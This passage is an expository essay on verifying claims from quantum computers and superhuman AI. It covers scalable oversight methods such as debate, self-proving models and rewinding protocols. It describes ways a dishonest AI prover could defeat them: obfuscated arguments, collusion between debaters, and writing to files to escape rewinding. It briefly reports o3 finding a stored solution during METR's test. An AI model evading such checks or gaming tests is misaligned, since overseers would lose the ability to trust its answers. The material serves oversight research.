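*Classical Verification of Quantum Computations* (Mahadev, 2018) extended the idea to every problem that a quantum computer can solve efficiently. Researchers already knew how to turn such a yes-or-no question into a question about energy. The verifier describes a system of qubits whose lowest possible energy is low if the answer is yes and clearly higher if it is no. The prover prepares a low-energy state, and the verifier estimates its energy by measuring the qubits. She needs only two kinds of measurement, one made directly and the other made after the mixing gate.

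The prover makes the measurements and could lie about them. In Mahadev's solution, the verifier sends the prover a pair of functions for each qubit. The two functions share their outputs if she wants the mixed measurement, as in the test above, and have no outputs in common if she wants the plain one. The prover can't tell which kind of pair it has received.

If the functions have no outputs in common, anyone with the trapdoor can work out the plain measurement result from the *y* that the prover sends back. If they share outputs, the verifier must correct the prover's reported result with a bit that only the trapdoor reveals, so the prover can't steer the result towards the answer it wants. In some rounds, the verifier asks for the inputs instead, to check that the prover used the functions. According to *Separating Non-Interactive Classical Verification of Quantum Computation from Falsifiable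 Assumptions* (2026), the exchange takes four messages.

In principle, this certifies the first part of a claim even when no classical computer could find or check the answers unaided. It assumes that learning with errors is hard even for quantum computers, because here the cheat may have one.

The obstacle is the hardware. Brakerski and colleagues estimated that their simpler test would need about 2,000 qubits for "50 bits of security", meaning that a cheat would need roughly 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion) steps. They hoped a clever design might need only 200 to 500 qubits. A large computer can do a quadrillion steps, so a cautious verifier would want bigger functions or a deadline. The quantum computer also has to compute the functions on the whole mix of inputs without errors ruining the mix, which is much harder than running a noisy random circuit and looking for a faint signal. Dominik Hangleiter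 writes on Quantum Frontiers that tests of this kind need about as many qubits and operations as factoring. Mahadev's protocol needs even more because it uses a pair of functions for every qubit it checks.

### Cheaper secrets

Several groups have tried to hide a secret in circuits that present or near-future quantum machines can run. Shepherd and Bremner made the first attempt in 2009. In their test, the verifier chooses a secret string *s* and designs a circuit around it. A quantum computer that runs the circuit returns strings that share an even number of 1s with *s* about 85% of the time. The rate is 50% for random strings and 75% for the best classical strategy Shepherd and Bremner knew. The verifier needs only a few hundred strings to tell 85% from 75%.

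*Quantum Complexity* (2010) acknowledges that the verifier has to believe nobody can fake the secret bias with a classical computer. She checks only that the strings are biased in the secret direction, not that they come from the right distribution, so the test is only as good as her confidence in that assumption.

*Forging quantum data* (Kahanamoku-Meyer, 2019) starts from the 75% strategy. The circuit's description is a table of 0s and 1s. The strategy is to pick two random strings, *a* and *b*, find the rows that share an odd number of 1s with both, and add those rows together. The resulting string shares an even number of 1s with *s* three times out of four.

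Kahanamoku-Meyer kept *a* fixed and changed only *b*. For half of all choices of *a*, every string produced this way shares an even number of 1s with *s*. Each string gives a linear equation for the bits of *s*, and with enough equations a program can solve for *s*. If that fails, the program tries another *a*. It found the secret in every circuit tested, up to hundreds of qubits, using one thread of an ordinary processor. It also solved a challenge for which Shepherd and Bremner had offered $25.

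Follow-up papers had given evidence that these circuits are hard to simulate. The attack doesn't contradict that evidence, because it never simulates them. As with XEB, passing the test turned out to be much easier than doing the task.

*Instantaneous Quantum Polynomial-Time Sampling and Verifiable Quantum Advantage* (2023) presented a repaired version that replaced the structure the attack had exploited. Its designers generalised Kahanamoku-Meyer's method, tried it on their own scheme and conjectured that the new secret was safe. The conjecture was wrong, and Hangleiter reports that the secret is quite easy to detect from the circuit's description in both the original and repaired versions.

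### Circuits with one likely answer

Another approach is to hide the answer itself. *On verifiable quantum advantage with peaked circuit sampling* (Aaronson and Zhang, 2024) proposes "peaked circuits", which look random but output one particular string with high probability. The verifier knows the string, so she only has to look for it among the samples. A cheat who guesses has almost no chance of including it.

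Aaronson and Zhang wanted a test that near-term quantum computers can pass, that classical computers can't pass, and that a classical computer can check. They observed that people know how to get any two of these properties together. Peaked circuits might provide all three, but they have to be built deliberately. Generating random circuits until one has a large peak is hopeless, because such peaks are exponentially rare.

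They therefore took a random circuit and added a few extra layers, which a computer adjusted to make one output string as likely as possible. With 12 qubits, 40 random layers and 10 adjusted ones, the most likely string had a probability of about 20%, compared with an average of 0.02%. They estimated that 50 qubits, 50 random layers and 25 adjusted ones could still give a peak probability of 0.05%, which an experiment could detect. But adjusting the layers requires simulating the circuit, so the method can't work for circuits too large to simulate.

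Gharibyan, Mullath and colleagues (2025), in *Heuristic Quantum Advantage with Peaked Circuits*, found a way around this for BlueQubit's experiment. They started with a shallow peaked circuit and inserted a long block of gates followed by its reverse. The two blocks cancel, so the circuit gets much deeper but keeps its peak. To hide the cancellation, they altered the gates and shuffled the qubits. Quantinuum's 56-qubit machine ran one of these circuits, with 1,917 two-qubit gates, and 17 of its 2,000 samples were the planted string. The design called for about 200, so noise destroyed most of the signal. But there are 72 quadrillion possible strings, so even one match would have been very strong evidence against guessing.

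The classical methods the team tried stopped working at around 700 gates. Gharibyan and colleagues compared their disguise to the hash functions used in cryptography, which also have no proof of security and are trusted because they have survived attacks. They published the circuits and invited people to break them.

Kremer and Dupuis (2026) describe in *Efficient Classical Simulation of Heuristic Peaked Quantum Circuits* how they broke the 1,917-gate circuit at IBM. Their program starts in the middle, where the block meets its reverse, and works outwards in both directions so that the gates cancel. Gharibyan and colleagues had tried this attack and found that the shuffled qubits stopped it. Kremer and Dupuis added a step that swaps neighbouring qubits and keeps any swap that makes the calculation smaller, which gradually undoes the shuffling. The program took 4,059 seconds on one GPU. In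 1,000 simulated samples, the planted string came up about 110 times.

The peak disappears unless the block and its reverse cancel, and a classical program can exploit any such cancellation. Kremer and Dupuis say that better disguises might slow their method down but wouldn't remove this weakness. They don't claim to have ruled out peaked circuits in general.

They would prefer a peak that comes from a hard problem. Deshpande, Hangleiter and others published one such proposal, Hidden Code Sampling, in 2025. LaRose explains that it uses quantum error correction to create the peak, by preparing an encoded state, applying a deliberate error and measuring. But on Quantum Frontiers, Hangleiter lists it among the attempts so far and says nobody has yet found good candidates for peaked circuits.

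That was still roughly the position in late 2026. In August, *Classical Verification of Quantum Advantage via Clifford Obfuscation* (2026) proposed another disguise, but called it largely unknown whether a peaked circuit can be both easy to build and hard to sample classically. In September, *Verifiable Quantum Advantage and Computation via Quantum Circuit Obfuscation* (2026) offered a test with a proof of security. The proof assumes that there is a way to rewrite quantum circuits so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two equivalent circuits was the original. This is progress because the assumption is precise and cryptographers can study it separately, but it is far less tested than learning with errors.

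BlueQubit's experiment also couldn't have convinced anyone who distrusted the company, because BlueQubit had planted the answer itself.

### Random numbers and a deadline

A verifier can also gain an advantage from time. Suppose a lottery buys random digits from an outside supplier. The lottery can't tell by looking at the digits whether they are fresh or come from a list the supplier made last year and sold to a friend. Certified randomness is a way to show that the supplier couldn't have known the digits in advance.

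The client uses a small amount of her own randomness to choose circuits that the supplier can't predict. She sends them to the supplier and accepts only strings returned within a short deadline. Later she picks some of the circuits at random and computes the XEB score of their strings on a supercomputer. Checking is as hard as simulating, but the client can take weeks, while a cheat has only seconds. A high score suggests that a quantum computer, whose measurement results are random, produced the strings in time.

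In *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor*, a team from JPMorganChase and Quantinuum sent circuits over the internet to a 56-qubit machine and collected 30,010 strings, one per circuit, at an average of about 2.2 seconds each. They checked 1,522 of the strings on several supercomputers, which together performed about 1.1 quintillion operations per second. The checked strings had an average score of 0.32. The team certified 71,313 random bits, or about 4% of the 1.7 million they received. They could certify so few because a cheat might have simulated some of the circuits and run the rest on a real quantum computer.

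Even the 71,313 bits depend on assumptions. The analysis covers only a restricted class of cheats with limited computing power, and it assumes they can't get a high score by some much faster method. Kalai and colleagues reject the whole approach for this reason. Besides objecting to the extrapolation, they argue that the results for small circuits might come from classical simulation, and that nobody can certify the quantum advantage that the randomness depends on. They also object that Quantinuum takes very few strings from each circuit, which makes the distribution hard to test and a flawed method easier to hide.

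The complaint about extrapolation is weak here, because the client computed exact scores for strings from the full-size circuits. The complaint about classical simulation is more serious. If the estimate of how fast classical computers can simulate the circuits were off by nearly as much as Google's was in 2019, the client would have no certified bits. But a cheat would need the better method on the day of the test, because an algorithm invented years later would come after the deadline for returning the strings.

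Trapdoors can do the same job without a supercomputer. In the randomness protocol of Brakerski and colleagues, the verifier usually asks for one of two inputs and records which one the machine returns. At a few unpredictable moments, she asks for an equation instead. A machine that could predict which input it would return could answer both questions at once, which would require breaking the cryptography. As long as the machine can't do that during the test, its choices must be random, even to an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power. *Efficient Certifiable Randomness from a Single Quantum Device* (2022) gets more random bits out of each message, but no one has a machine large enough to run either protocol securely.

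### The test reported in September 2026

A team at Quantinuum ran a test that didn't rely on any unproved assumption about hard problems, and described it in *Unconditional and exponentially large violation of classicality* (Benedetti, Marin-Sanchez and colleagues, 2025). Several news outlets covered the test in September 2026, including ScienceAlert, under the headline *Quantum Computers Just Passed a Test That Classical Computers Fundamentally Can't* (Starr, 2026).

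The test is a game between a referee and a player. The referee secretly divides all *n*-bit strings into two halves and sends the player a quantum state that is an equal mix of the strings in one half. The player has to return a string from the other half, and gains a point for a right answer or loses a point for a wrong one.

With three bits there are eight strings, four in each half. A classical player can only measure the state, which gives one string from the wrong half, and then guess one of the other seven. Four of those are right, so the average score is 4/7 − 3/7 = 1/7. With n bits the average is 1/(2ⁿ − 1), and Benedetti and colleagues proved that no classical strategy does better.

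Before measuring, a quantum player can move the whole mix to the other half by replacing each amplitude *a* with twice the average amplitude minus *a*. In the three-bit game, four amplitudes are 1/2 and four are 0, so the average is 1/4. Each 1/2 becomes 0 and each 0 becomes 1/2. The player then measures and always gets a right answer.

An earlier version of the game, in *Provable and Verifiable Quantum Advantage in Sample Complexity* (2025), needed a cryptographic assumption. The new version avoids it by planting a secret. The referee chooses a random string *u*, and the two halves are the strings that share an even number of 1s with *u* and those that share an odd number. To check an answer, the referee only has to count the 1s it shares with *u*.

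Quantinuum played the game with strings of up to 37 bits, using up to 55 qubits. The results beat the classical limit at every size. At 37 bits, a classical strategy would have had about a 0.25% chance of doing as well. The machine's scores tended to fall as the game got bigger. The reports emphasized an exponentially growing advantage, which is the ratio of the machine's score to the classical limit. That ratio grew because the limit roughly halves with each extra bit. At 37 bits the limit is one part in 137 billion, so the machine only had to do detectably better than guessing.

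The limit is proven, but only for a player who receives qubits and knows nothing else about the secret. A laptop given *u* and the half the referee used wins every round. The referee therefore needs a trusted quantum device and must not leak anything. The referee must also send only one copy of each state, because with somewhat more than *n* copies, a classical player could measure them all and solve for *u* with linear equations, much as Kahanamoku-Meyer did.

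Quantinuum's experiment didn't enforce these conditions. The referee and the player were two parts of a program running on the same machine, which Benedetti and colleagues acknowledge is a loophole. They also prove that if neither device is trustworthy, the two can collude to get a perfect score without a quantum computer. Swayne (2026), in *Game On*, also notes that the test needs trusted components. The experiment is good evidence that the machine can handle a superposition of many qubits. But it isn't a test for an untrusted server, and it doesn't show that a quantum computer is faster at anything, because the classical player loses for lack of information, not computing power.

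### What a tester can plant for an AI

The trapdoor test works because an ordinary program can be rewound but a quantum measurement can't be undone. No such physical difference separates superhuman thinking from human thinking, and an AI model is itself a program that a judge could rewind. But the simpler method of writing a question around a known answer also works for AI.

Some problems are much easier to set than to solve. A tester can multiply two primes and ask for the factors. She can put a subtle flaw in a large, carefully checked program and ask the AI to find it. She can invent a physical law, use it to generate noisy measurements and ask which law produced them. Or she can cover a legible part of a damaged inscription and ask for the missing words. In each case she knows the answer in advance, so she can grade problems that no human could solve. If the AI succeeds where the best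 human teams fail, she knows its answers are right and has some evidence that people couldn't have produced them.

A tester can also ask about her own unpublished results, such as a new theorem or the outcome of an experiment. These questions are closer to real research than artificial puzzles. However, someone has already answered them, so an AI that gets them right has matched that person, not surpassed everyone. It may have been much faster, but that is a different claim. The questions also work only once, since a developer who has seen them can train the next model on them.

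*Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale* (Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AIs test one another, but it objects to planted secrets. An AI that can win by stumping its opponent could ask "What number am I thinking of?", which nobody would take as a sign of intelligence. Asking for the factors of a huge number is a less obvious version of the same trick. The setter knows the factors because it chose them, and the solver fails because the calculation is too long, so the result shows which AI holds the secret, not which one reasons better.

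They are right about a contest in which the setter gets credit for the solver's failure, but the objection is weaker when the setter isn't competing and only success counts. An AI that factors a well-chosen 600-digit number has done something remarkable, even though the setter did nothing clever. An AI that fails may still reason better than any human. So planted problems can support a claim of superhuman ability at a particular task, but they are a poor way to rank two systems that both fail.

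What happened to the less demanding quantum tests suggests a more practical worry, that the AI may find the secret without having the ability being tested. A planted flaw may stand out because the tester's style differs from that of the surrounding code. An invented law may be neater than real ones, and simulated noise may be more regular than real noise. Noticing such differences won't help an AI find a flaw that nobody planted. The answer must also be kept where the AI can't access it. In METR's test of o3, the model found the stored solution in memory. Designers are also bad judges of how well they have hidden something, as BlueQubit's circuits showed.

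Planted questions are most useful when the AI can't tell them from real ones. Mahadev's verification protocol relies on a cryptographic assumption that the quantum computer can't distinguish the protocol's two kinds of functions, but no such guarantee exists for questions in plain English. Some questions, such as which economic policy is best for a country, can't be planted because nobody can start with the answer and build the question around it.

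Other people also have to trust the tester. She can publish an encrypted copy of the answers before the test and release the key afterwards to prove that she didn't change them to suit the result, but this doesn't show that she kept them from the AI's developer. A company that sets its own planted problems therefore gives outsiders little reason to believe the score, and a sceptic should write some of the problems herself.

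## Can an AI prove its answers to a weaker judge?

A planted question works only if the tester knows the answer in advance. If an AI can attach a proof to its answer, the judge doesn't need to know the answer or trust the AI. The simplest case is a mathematical proof that a computer program can check. In the proof checker Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step, so the judge needs to trust only the kernel.

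On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version for Lean, as Scott Aaronson reported that month in *The Mathocalypse*. The conjecture had been open since 2002. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on it for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

The conjecture is about puzzles in which a player gives each of many points one of *k* colours. Every rule links two points, and the colour of one determines the colour of the other. If some colouring obeys all the rules, you can find it easily by choosing a colour for one point, following the rules to the others, and trying a different first colour if that fails. The puzzles are hard when even the best colouring breaks a few rules. According to the conjecture, if there are enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell a puzzle where 99% of the rules can be obeyed from one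 where no more than 1% can. This means that a fast method for telling them apart would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. The same goes for 99.9% and 0.1%, and so on.

Lean guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but people have to check that the statement means what they intend. For example, computer scientists show that a puzzle is NP-hard by translating other problems into it, and the translation has to be fast. If the formal definition left out the speed requirement, the translator could take unlimited time to solve the original problem, then output one of two ready-made puzzles depending on the answer. The theorem would be easy to prove but worthless, and Lean would still accept it. So a specialist has to read the statement and every definition it uses, but not the proof.

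A dishonest prover makes this harder. A Lean file can define its own notation, so a familiar symbol may not mean what the judge expects. It can also add axioms, though Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on. The judge can avoid most of these tricks by writing the statement herself and leaving only the proof to the AI.

A proof also certifies only one answer, not the AI's overall record. In summer 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems on which no one had made progress for at least a decade, with Lean versions of the results. Willison (2026) pointed out that there was no news of how many other problems the company had tried and failed to solve.

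### How a conversation can catch a false sum

Some true claims have no known proof that is short enough to write down. Suppose an AI claims that exactly 412 million of the roughly one billion ways to set 30 switches turn on a lamp. A complete list would convince the judge, but she would have to check a billion settings. In an interactive proof, she instead asks the AI a series of random questions.

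The first step is to turn the claim into arithmetic. If 1 means on and 0 means off, "*x* and *y*" becomes *xy* and "not *x*" becomes 1 − *x*. The wiring becomes a formula that equals 1 if a setting turns on the lamp and 0 if it doesn't, so the AI's claim is about the sum of the formula's billion values. Sum-check, a protocol from around 1990, lets a weak verifier check such a sum.

For example, let *g*(*x*, *y*) = 2*x* + 3*xy* + *y*. When *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1, *g* takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 6, and the prover claims that these add up to 9. Both sides work modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101.

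1. The prover adds up *g* over the two values of *y* but leaves *x* open. This gives 7*x* + 1, which it sends to the verifier.
2. The verifier puts in *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, gets 1 and 8, and confirms that they add up to 9. She then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5, and calculates 7 × 5 + 1 = 36.
3. The prover now has to show that *g*(5, 0) + *g*(5, 1) = 36. It sends *g*(5, *y*) = 10 + 16*y*.
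4. The verifier puts in *y* = 0 and *y* = 1, gets 10 and 26, and confirms that they add up to 36. She picks another random number, say 7, and calculates 10 + 16 × 7 = 122, which is 21 modulo 101.
5. She works out *g*(5, 7) from the original formula. This is 10 + 105 + 7 = 122, which is also 21, so she accepts.

Suppose instead that the prover claims the sum is 10. It can't send 7*x* + 1, because that gives a sum of 9, so it has to send another line, such as 8*x* + 1. Two different lines meet at no more than one point, so the false line agrees with the true one for at most one of the 101 possible challenges. At *x* = 5 the false line gives 41 instead of 36. The prover then has to defend the false sum 41, perhaps by sending 10 + 21*y*. At the challenge *y* = 7 this gives 157, which is 56 modulo 101, and the verifier rejects it because she gets 21.

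The cheat has at most one lucky challenge in each round, so a false sum survives with probability at most 2/101, or about 2%. The verifier can make this probability as small as it likes by choosing a larger modulus. With 30 variables, none above the first power, the verifier reads 30 short messages instead of adding up a billion values, and with a modulus of 2⁶¹ − 1 the cheat's chance of success is less than one in 70 quadrillion.

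The protocol works because it spreads an error out. A verifier who checked a few of the billion values at random would almost certainly miss a single wrong one. In sum-check, one wrong value changes the total, and a prover who lies about the total has to send a line that is wrong almost everywhere.

But the prover must not know the challenges in advance. If it knew that the verifier would pick *x* = 5, it could claim a sum of 10 and send 63*x* + 24. This gives 24 and 87 at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, which add up to 111, or 10 modulo 101. At *x* = 5 it gives 339, or 36 modulo 101, the same value as the true line. The prover could then answer honestly from there on, and the verifier would accept the false sum.

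Adi Shamir published the theorem that describes the reach of this method, IP = PSPACE, in 1992. A prover can convince a fast verifier of the answer to exactly those problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. These include working out who wins a board game with perfect play, if the number of moves has a reasonable limit. An AI could therefore, in principle, prove that a chess move wins, even though no short certificate exists.

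But the prover has to be able to do the calculation. To prove a typical chess move correct in this way, an AI might have to work through an astronomical number of positions, which a program that simply plays well can't do. Later "doubly efficient" protocols cover only calculations that the prover can finish in a reasonable time.

### Questions that only a person can answer

Many tasks people want from AI have no formula. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of a long legal contract in which every passage has to be right, and only a human expert can judge whether it is. (Yael Tauman Kalai is a cryptographer, not the quantum sceptic Gil Kalai.) In theoretical terms, the expert is an oracle, a source of answers whose inner workings nobody can inspect. The aim is to check the AI's verdict while asking the expert as few questions as possible.

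Sum-check fails here at its last step. In the earlier example, the variables stood for yes or no, but the verifier had to work out *g*(5, 7), which she could do only because she had a formula for *g*. A lawyer can judge passage 12, which is 1100 in binary, but no passage corresponds to 1100 with some of its digits replaced by a 5 and a 7.

No better protocol can solve this for every task. Chen and colleagues cite a result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that such proofs can't exist for all calculations that consult an oracle. Suppose the verdict on a contract depends on the one wrong passage among its 10,000. An expert who reads 100 passages at random has a 1% chance of finding it. The AI's proof can't help her find it, because the other passages don't show which one is wrong.

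Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that an interactive proof is relevant to AI safety only if it works with any oracle. This requirement is reasonable for contracts and policy advice, but too strong for mathematics and much of programming, where fixed rules determine whether an answer is right.

### Adding an opponent

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way around the problem in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two AIs defend different answers, and the judge only has to settle the last point they disagree on. Suppose one AI says the contract has 12 bad passages and the other says 13. The first AI divides its count between the two halves of the contract, for example 5 and 7. The second says which of these numbers is wrong, and the first divides its count for that half in the same way. After at most 14 divisions they disagree about a single passage,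 and a lawyer reads it.

The lawyer answers only ordinary questions, so this works with any oracle. Irving and colleagues proved that ideal debates can settle the same large class of problems as ordinary interactive proofs. This result assumes that one of the two AIs tells the truth. If both say there are 12 mistakes, nobody looks for the thirteenth. This could happen because they cooperate, or because they had similar training and both missed it. Chen and colleagues add that the AIs need equal abilities and a reason to argue properly. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that their hope depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie.

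In 2020 Beth Barnes described the obfuscated-arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater builds an argument whose flaw is very hard to find. Suppose an AI claims that a 600-digit number is prime, and argues that it has no factor in the first range of candidates, none in the second, and so on. Its opponent can tell from a standard test that the number isn't prime, but not which range contains a factor, so it can't point to the false step. Here the opponent could show the judge the test instead, but a legal or scientific argument may have no such shortcut. The judge then sees an opponent that can't find a mistake, just as she would if the argument were sound. In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a form of debate meant to avoid this problem.

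Some experiments support debate. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, cite three studies in which judges were more accurate when they heard two AIs debate than when they questioned a single AI that had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Many of the mistakes people made when judging the single AI came from it hiding the relevant evidence. This supports having an opponent, but the studies, like sandwiching, needed questions with known answers.

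### Proofs from a single AI

Self-proving models, which Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum introduced in 2024, need no opponent. A self-proving model learns to prove each answer to a verifier program that people have written in advance. For example, a model asked for the largest number that divides both 252 and 198 can answer 18 and add that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. The verifier checks that 18 divides both numbers and that the equation is right. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide 4 × 252 − 5 × 198, so it can't be larger than 18.

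The verifier almost never accepts a false answer, no matter which model produced it. The guarantee that the model can prove its true answers is weaker. It holds only on average over a range of questions, so an answer without a valid proof may still be right. The method also works only for questions where people already have a way to check a proof, which excludes the contract.

Chen and colleagues do bring in human judgment, but only for robust calculations, whose results stay the same even if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Suppose an AI has to decide whether most of a company's 10,000 customer complaints are justified, and 70% of them are. To defend the wrong verdict, it would have to misreport at least 20% of the complaints. A person who reads 21 complaints at random would have a less than 1% chance (0.8²¹) of missing every false report.

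In their protocol, the AI in effect commits to a full list of questions and answers and proves that its result follows from the list. Checking that the result follows is an ordinary calculation, so known interactive proofs can handle it. The verifier then picks a few entries and asks the person whether they are right. When later questions depend on earlier answers, a cheating AI could change the list after learning which entries the verifier wants to see. To prevent this, the AI has to send checksums of the list at the start, which are short summaries that limit how it can change the list later.

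Some versions of the protocol have statistical soundness, but the verifier's work grows with the number of questions in the calculation. Another version reduces that work to roughly the time needed to read the input and check about 1/ε answers, but it relies on cryptography.

Chen and colleagues also consider oracles that behave like a simple formula, such as a database that someone has extended to give an answer at points like (5, 7). The verifier then needs only one query, though this version also relies on cryptography. But calculating one of those extra answers generally takes a pass through the whole database, so someone the verifier trusts would have to do it.

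They expect many tasks to be robust because human judgment is unreliable, and a verdict that a few mistakes could overturn isn't worth much. If a task isn't robust, they suggest asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. That helps against honest mistakes, but it doesn't make the contract robust. If five lawyers read each of 10,000 passages, they give 50,000 answers, and an AI can hide the one bad passage by changing three answers, or 0.006% of the total. To have a 99% chance of catching the lie, the verifier would need about 77,000 random samples, so checking all 50,000 answers would be quicker. A looser claim, such as that at least 99% of the passages are sound, is much easier to check, as long as the true figure isn't close to 99%.

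### Rewinding the prover

In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, by Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), the judge actually rewinds the AI, whereas the trapdoor test used rewinding only as a step in a proof. The judge runs the AI on her own machine, and after each rewind the AI has no memory of the question she just asked.

Their protocol also applies to robust calculations. The AI computes a long string that encodes the oracle's answers and every step of the calculation, but doesn't send it. The verifier then saves the AI's state, asks for one small piece of the string, rewinds the AI to the saved state and asks for another. Each reply can depend only on the saved state and the current question, so the AI can't adjust one answer to fit another. The encoding spreads errors out, much as sum-check does, so checking a few pieces is enough.

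The soundness is statistical, and the AI's work grows only in proportion to the size of the calculation. The number of oracle questions needed depends on how robust the calculation is, not on how many oracle questions the calculation contains.

Guan and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. The oracle was a small program that reads only six pixels of an image and names the right digit 59% of the time. The calculation determined whether most of a large number of these six-pixel views favoured a particular digit. The verifier typically needed about 76 oracle queries for any number of views from 2⁸ (256) to 2²⁶ (about 67 million). Its chance of accepting a false result was less than one in a trillion.

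The verifier needed 76 queries because the result was robust. About 31% of the answers would have had to change to reverse it, and the chance that 76 queries would all miss those changes is 0.69⁷⁶, or less than one in a trillion. If changing 1% had been enough, the verifier would have needed about 2,750 queries for the same confidence. Guan and colleagues had selected 50 images on which the result was fairly robust.

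They acknowledge that the verifier didn't need the AI in this experiment. It could have sampled about the same number of glimpses itself and counted which answer most of them favoured. The protocol is useful when later steps depend on the oracle's earlier answers, but these calculations had no such steps. For the largest calculations, the AI took about 60 times as long as doing the calculation directly. Looking up the oracle's answers took almost no time here, and the extra time would matter much less with a slow oracle.

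The guarantee fails if the AI can store information anywhere the verifier doesn't rewind. An AI agent that can write to a file or send a message, for example, could record the earlier questions. The verifier therefore needs control of the whole machine. A laboratory checking its own model or an auditor with enough access can have that control, but a customer using the model over the internet can't.

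### Judges who make mistakes

In these two protocols, human answers define what is right, and a computer program does the checking. Zhang and colleagues study the case where a person does the checking and sometimes makes mistakes. The AI makes a claim, and the person checks it one detail at a time. She rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it after enough checks succeed.

More checks make a false claim less likely to be accepted, but if the judge makes mistakes, they also make a true claim less likely to be accepted. Suppose a false claim would pass a correctly done check at most half the time, and the judge makes a mistake in one check out of 20. A false claim then passes each check at most 55% of the time, so requiring it to pass eight checks reduces its chance of acceptance to below 1%. But if every mistake makes a true claim fail, a true claim passes all eight only 66% of the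 time, even if the AI answers every question perfectly.

Small checks are worthwhile only if each has a good chance of exposing a lie. One example from Zhang and colleagues is a conference schedule, where an organiser checks randomly chosen requirements for conflicts. If the schedule has 200 requirements and one conflict, each check has a 1 in 200 chance of finding it. She would need about 920 random checks for a 99% chance of finding the conflict, so checking all 200 once would be quicker.

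Their matrix example is better. To check that *A* times *B* is *C*, where all three are large tables of numbers, the judge picks a random column *v* of 0s and 1s. She multiplies *B* by *v*, then multiplies *A* by the result, and compares this with *C* times *v*. This takes much less work than multiplying the tables and catches a wrong *C* at least half the time. Under Zhang and colleagues' assumptions about human effort, five such checks meet the targets for both kinds of error, while one attempt at the full multiplication doesn't.

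No human took part in their experiments, so those assumptions remain untested. Earlier evidence is mixed. In a 2020 study they cite, each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

### What if the AI can break the cryptography?

Guan and colleagues explain that most proof systems in use today, notably in blockchains, are succinct non-interactive arguments (SNARGs), short proofs that people can check without questioning the prover. In a common design, the prover generates the challenges itself by applying a hash function, which turns any message into unpredictable-looking digits, to its own messages. A cheat can then try different false messages until one produces a challenge it can pass. At odds of 2 in 101, that would take about 50 attempts. Designers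 therefore aim to make cheating take about 2¹²⁸ attempts. With rewinding, the verifier sees every attempt, so odds of one in 2⁴⁰ are enough.

The soundness of a SNARG is computational, meaning it depends on the prover being unable to break the hash function or any other cryptography in the design. That assumption is especially weak for a superhuman prover, because the main evidence that a cryptographic problem is hard is that people have tried and failed to solve it, and the claim under test is that the AI can do things people can't.

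AI systems broke several assumptions of this kind in 2026. The most direct warning was an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures designed to resist quantum computers. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, so breaking a 128-bit key would take 2⁶⁴ steps instead of 2¹²⁸. The model needed 60 hours, after experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding it. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no proof system in use was affected.

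Other results matter more to theorists. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refutes the 3SUM hypothesis and a related one, using a proof from an internal Anthropic model. The first hypothesis concerns how fast an algorithm can find three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and the second how fast it can find the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. For 3SUM, the running time falls from about *n*² to *n*^1.9992, which saves about 1% on a list of a million numbers, before any overheads. The common proof systems don't rely on either hypothesis.

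The Exponential Time Hypothesis is about 3SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for *n* variables to satisfy a list of conditions that involve up to three variables each. According to the hypothesis, the time this takes in the worst case grows exponentially with *n*. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it in October 2026. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of the new algorithms as

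2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*).

The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than *n*. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the exponent for a million variables would still be about 0.97*n*. Brunner and colleagues show that many results based on the hypothesis still hold, almost unchanged, under a weaker hypothesis from 1990, which the new algorithms don't contradict. Deployed proof systems don't normally depend directly on either hypothesis.

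Elliptic curves are a more serious concern because many deployed SNARGs use them. Points on such a curve can be added together, and the security relies on the difficulty of working out how many times someone has added a point to itself. Guan and colleagues cite a preprint of 28 October 2026 by Akshima, Kiltz and others that builds on the new 3SAT algorithms to solve this problem in less than exponential time. That result is about very large keys and doesn't by itself break the ones in use.

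A more practical attack may also exist. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to newer cryptography. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's explanation that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that US agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat.

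The advisory didn't name the weakened systems. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) collects reports that one of them is P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken in the cryptographers' sense, which may just mean that an attack takes less work than it should. As of 4 December, nobody had published the details. int08h also asks whether the weakness extends to pairings, a special operation on certain other curves. This is the important question for proof systems because many SNARGs are built on pairings.

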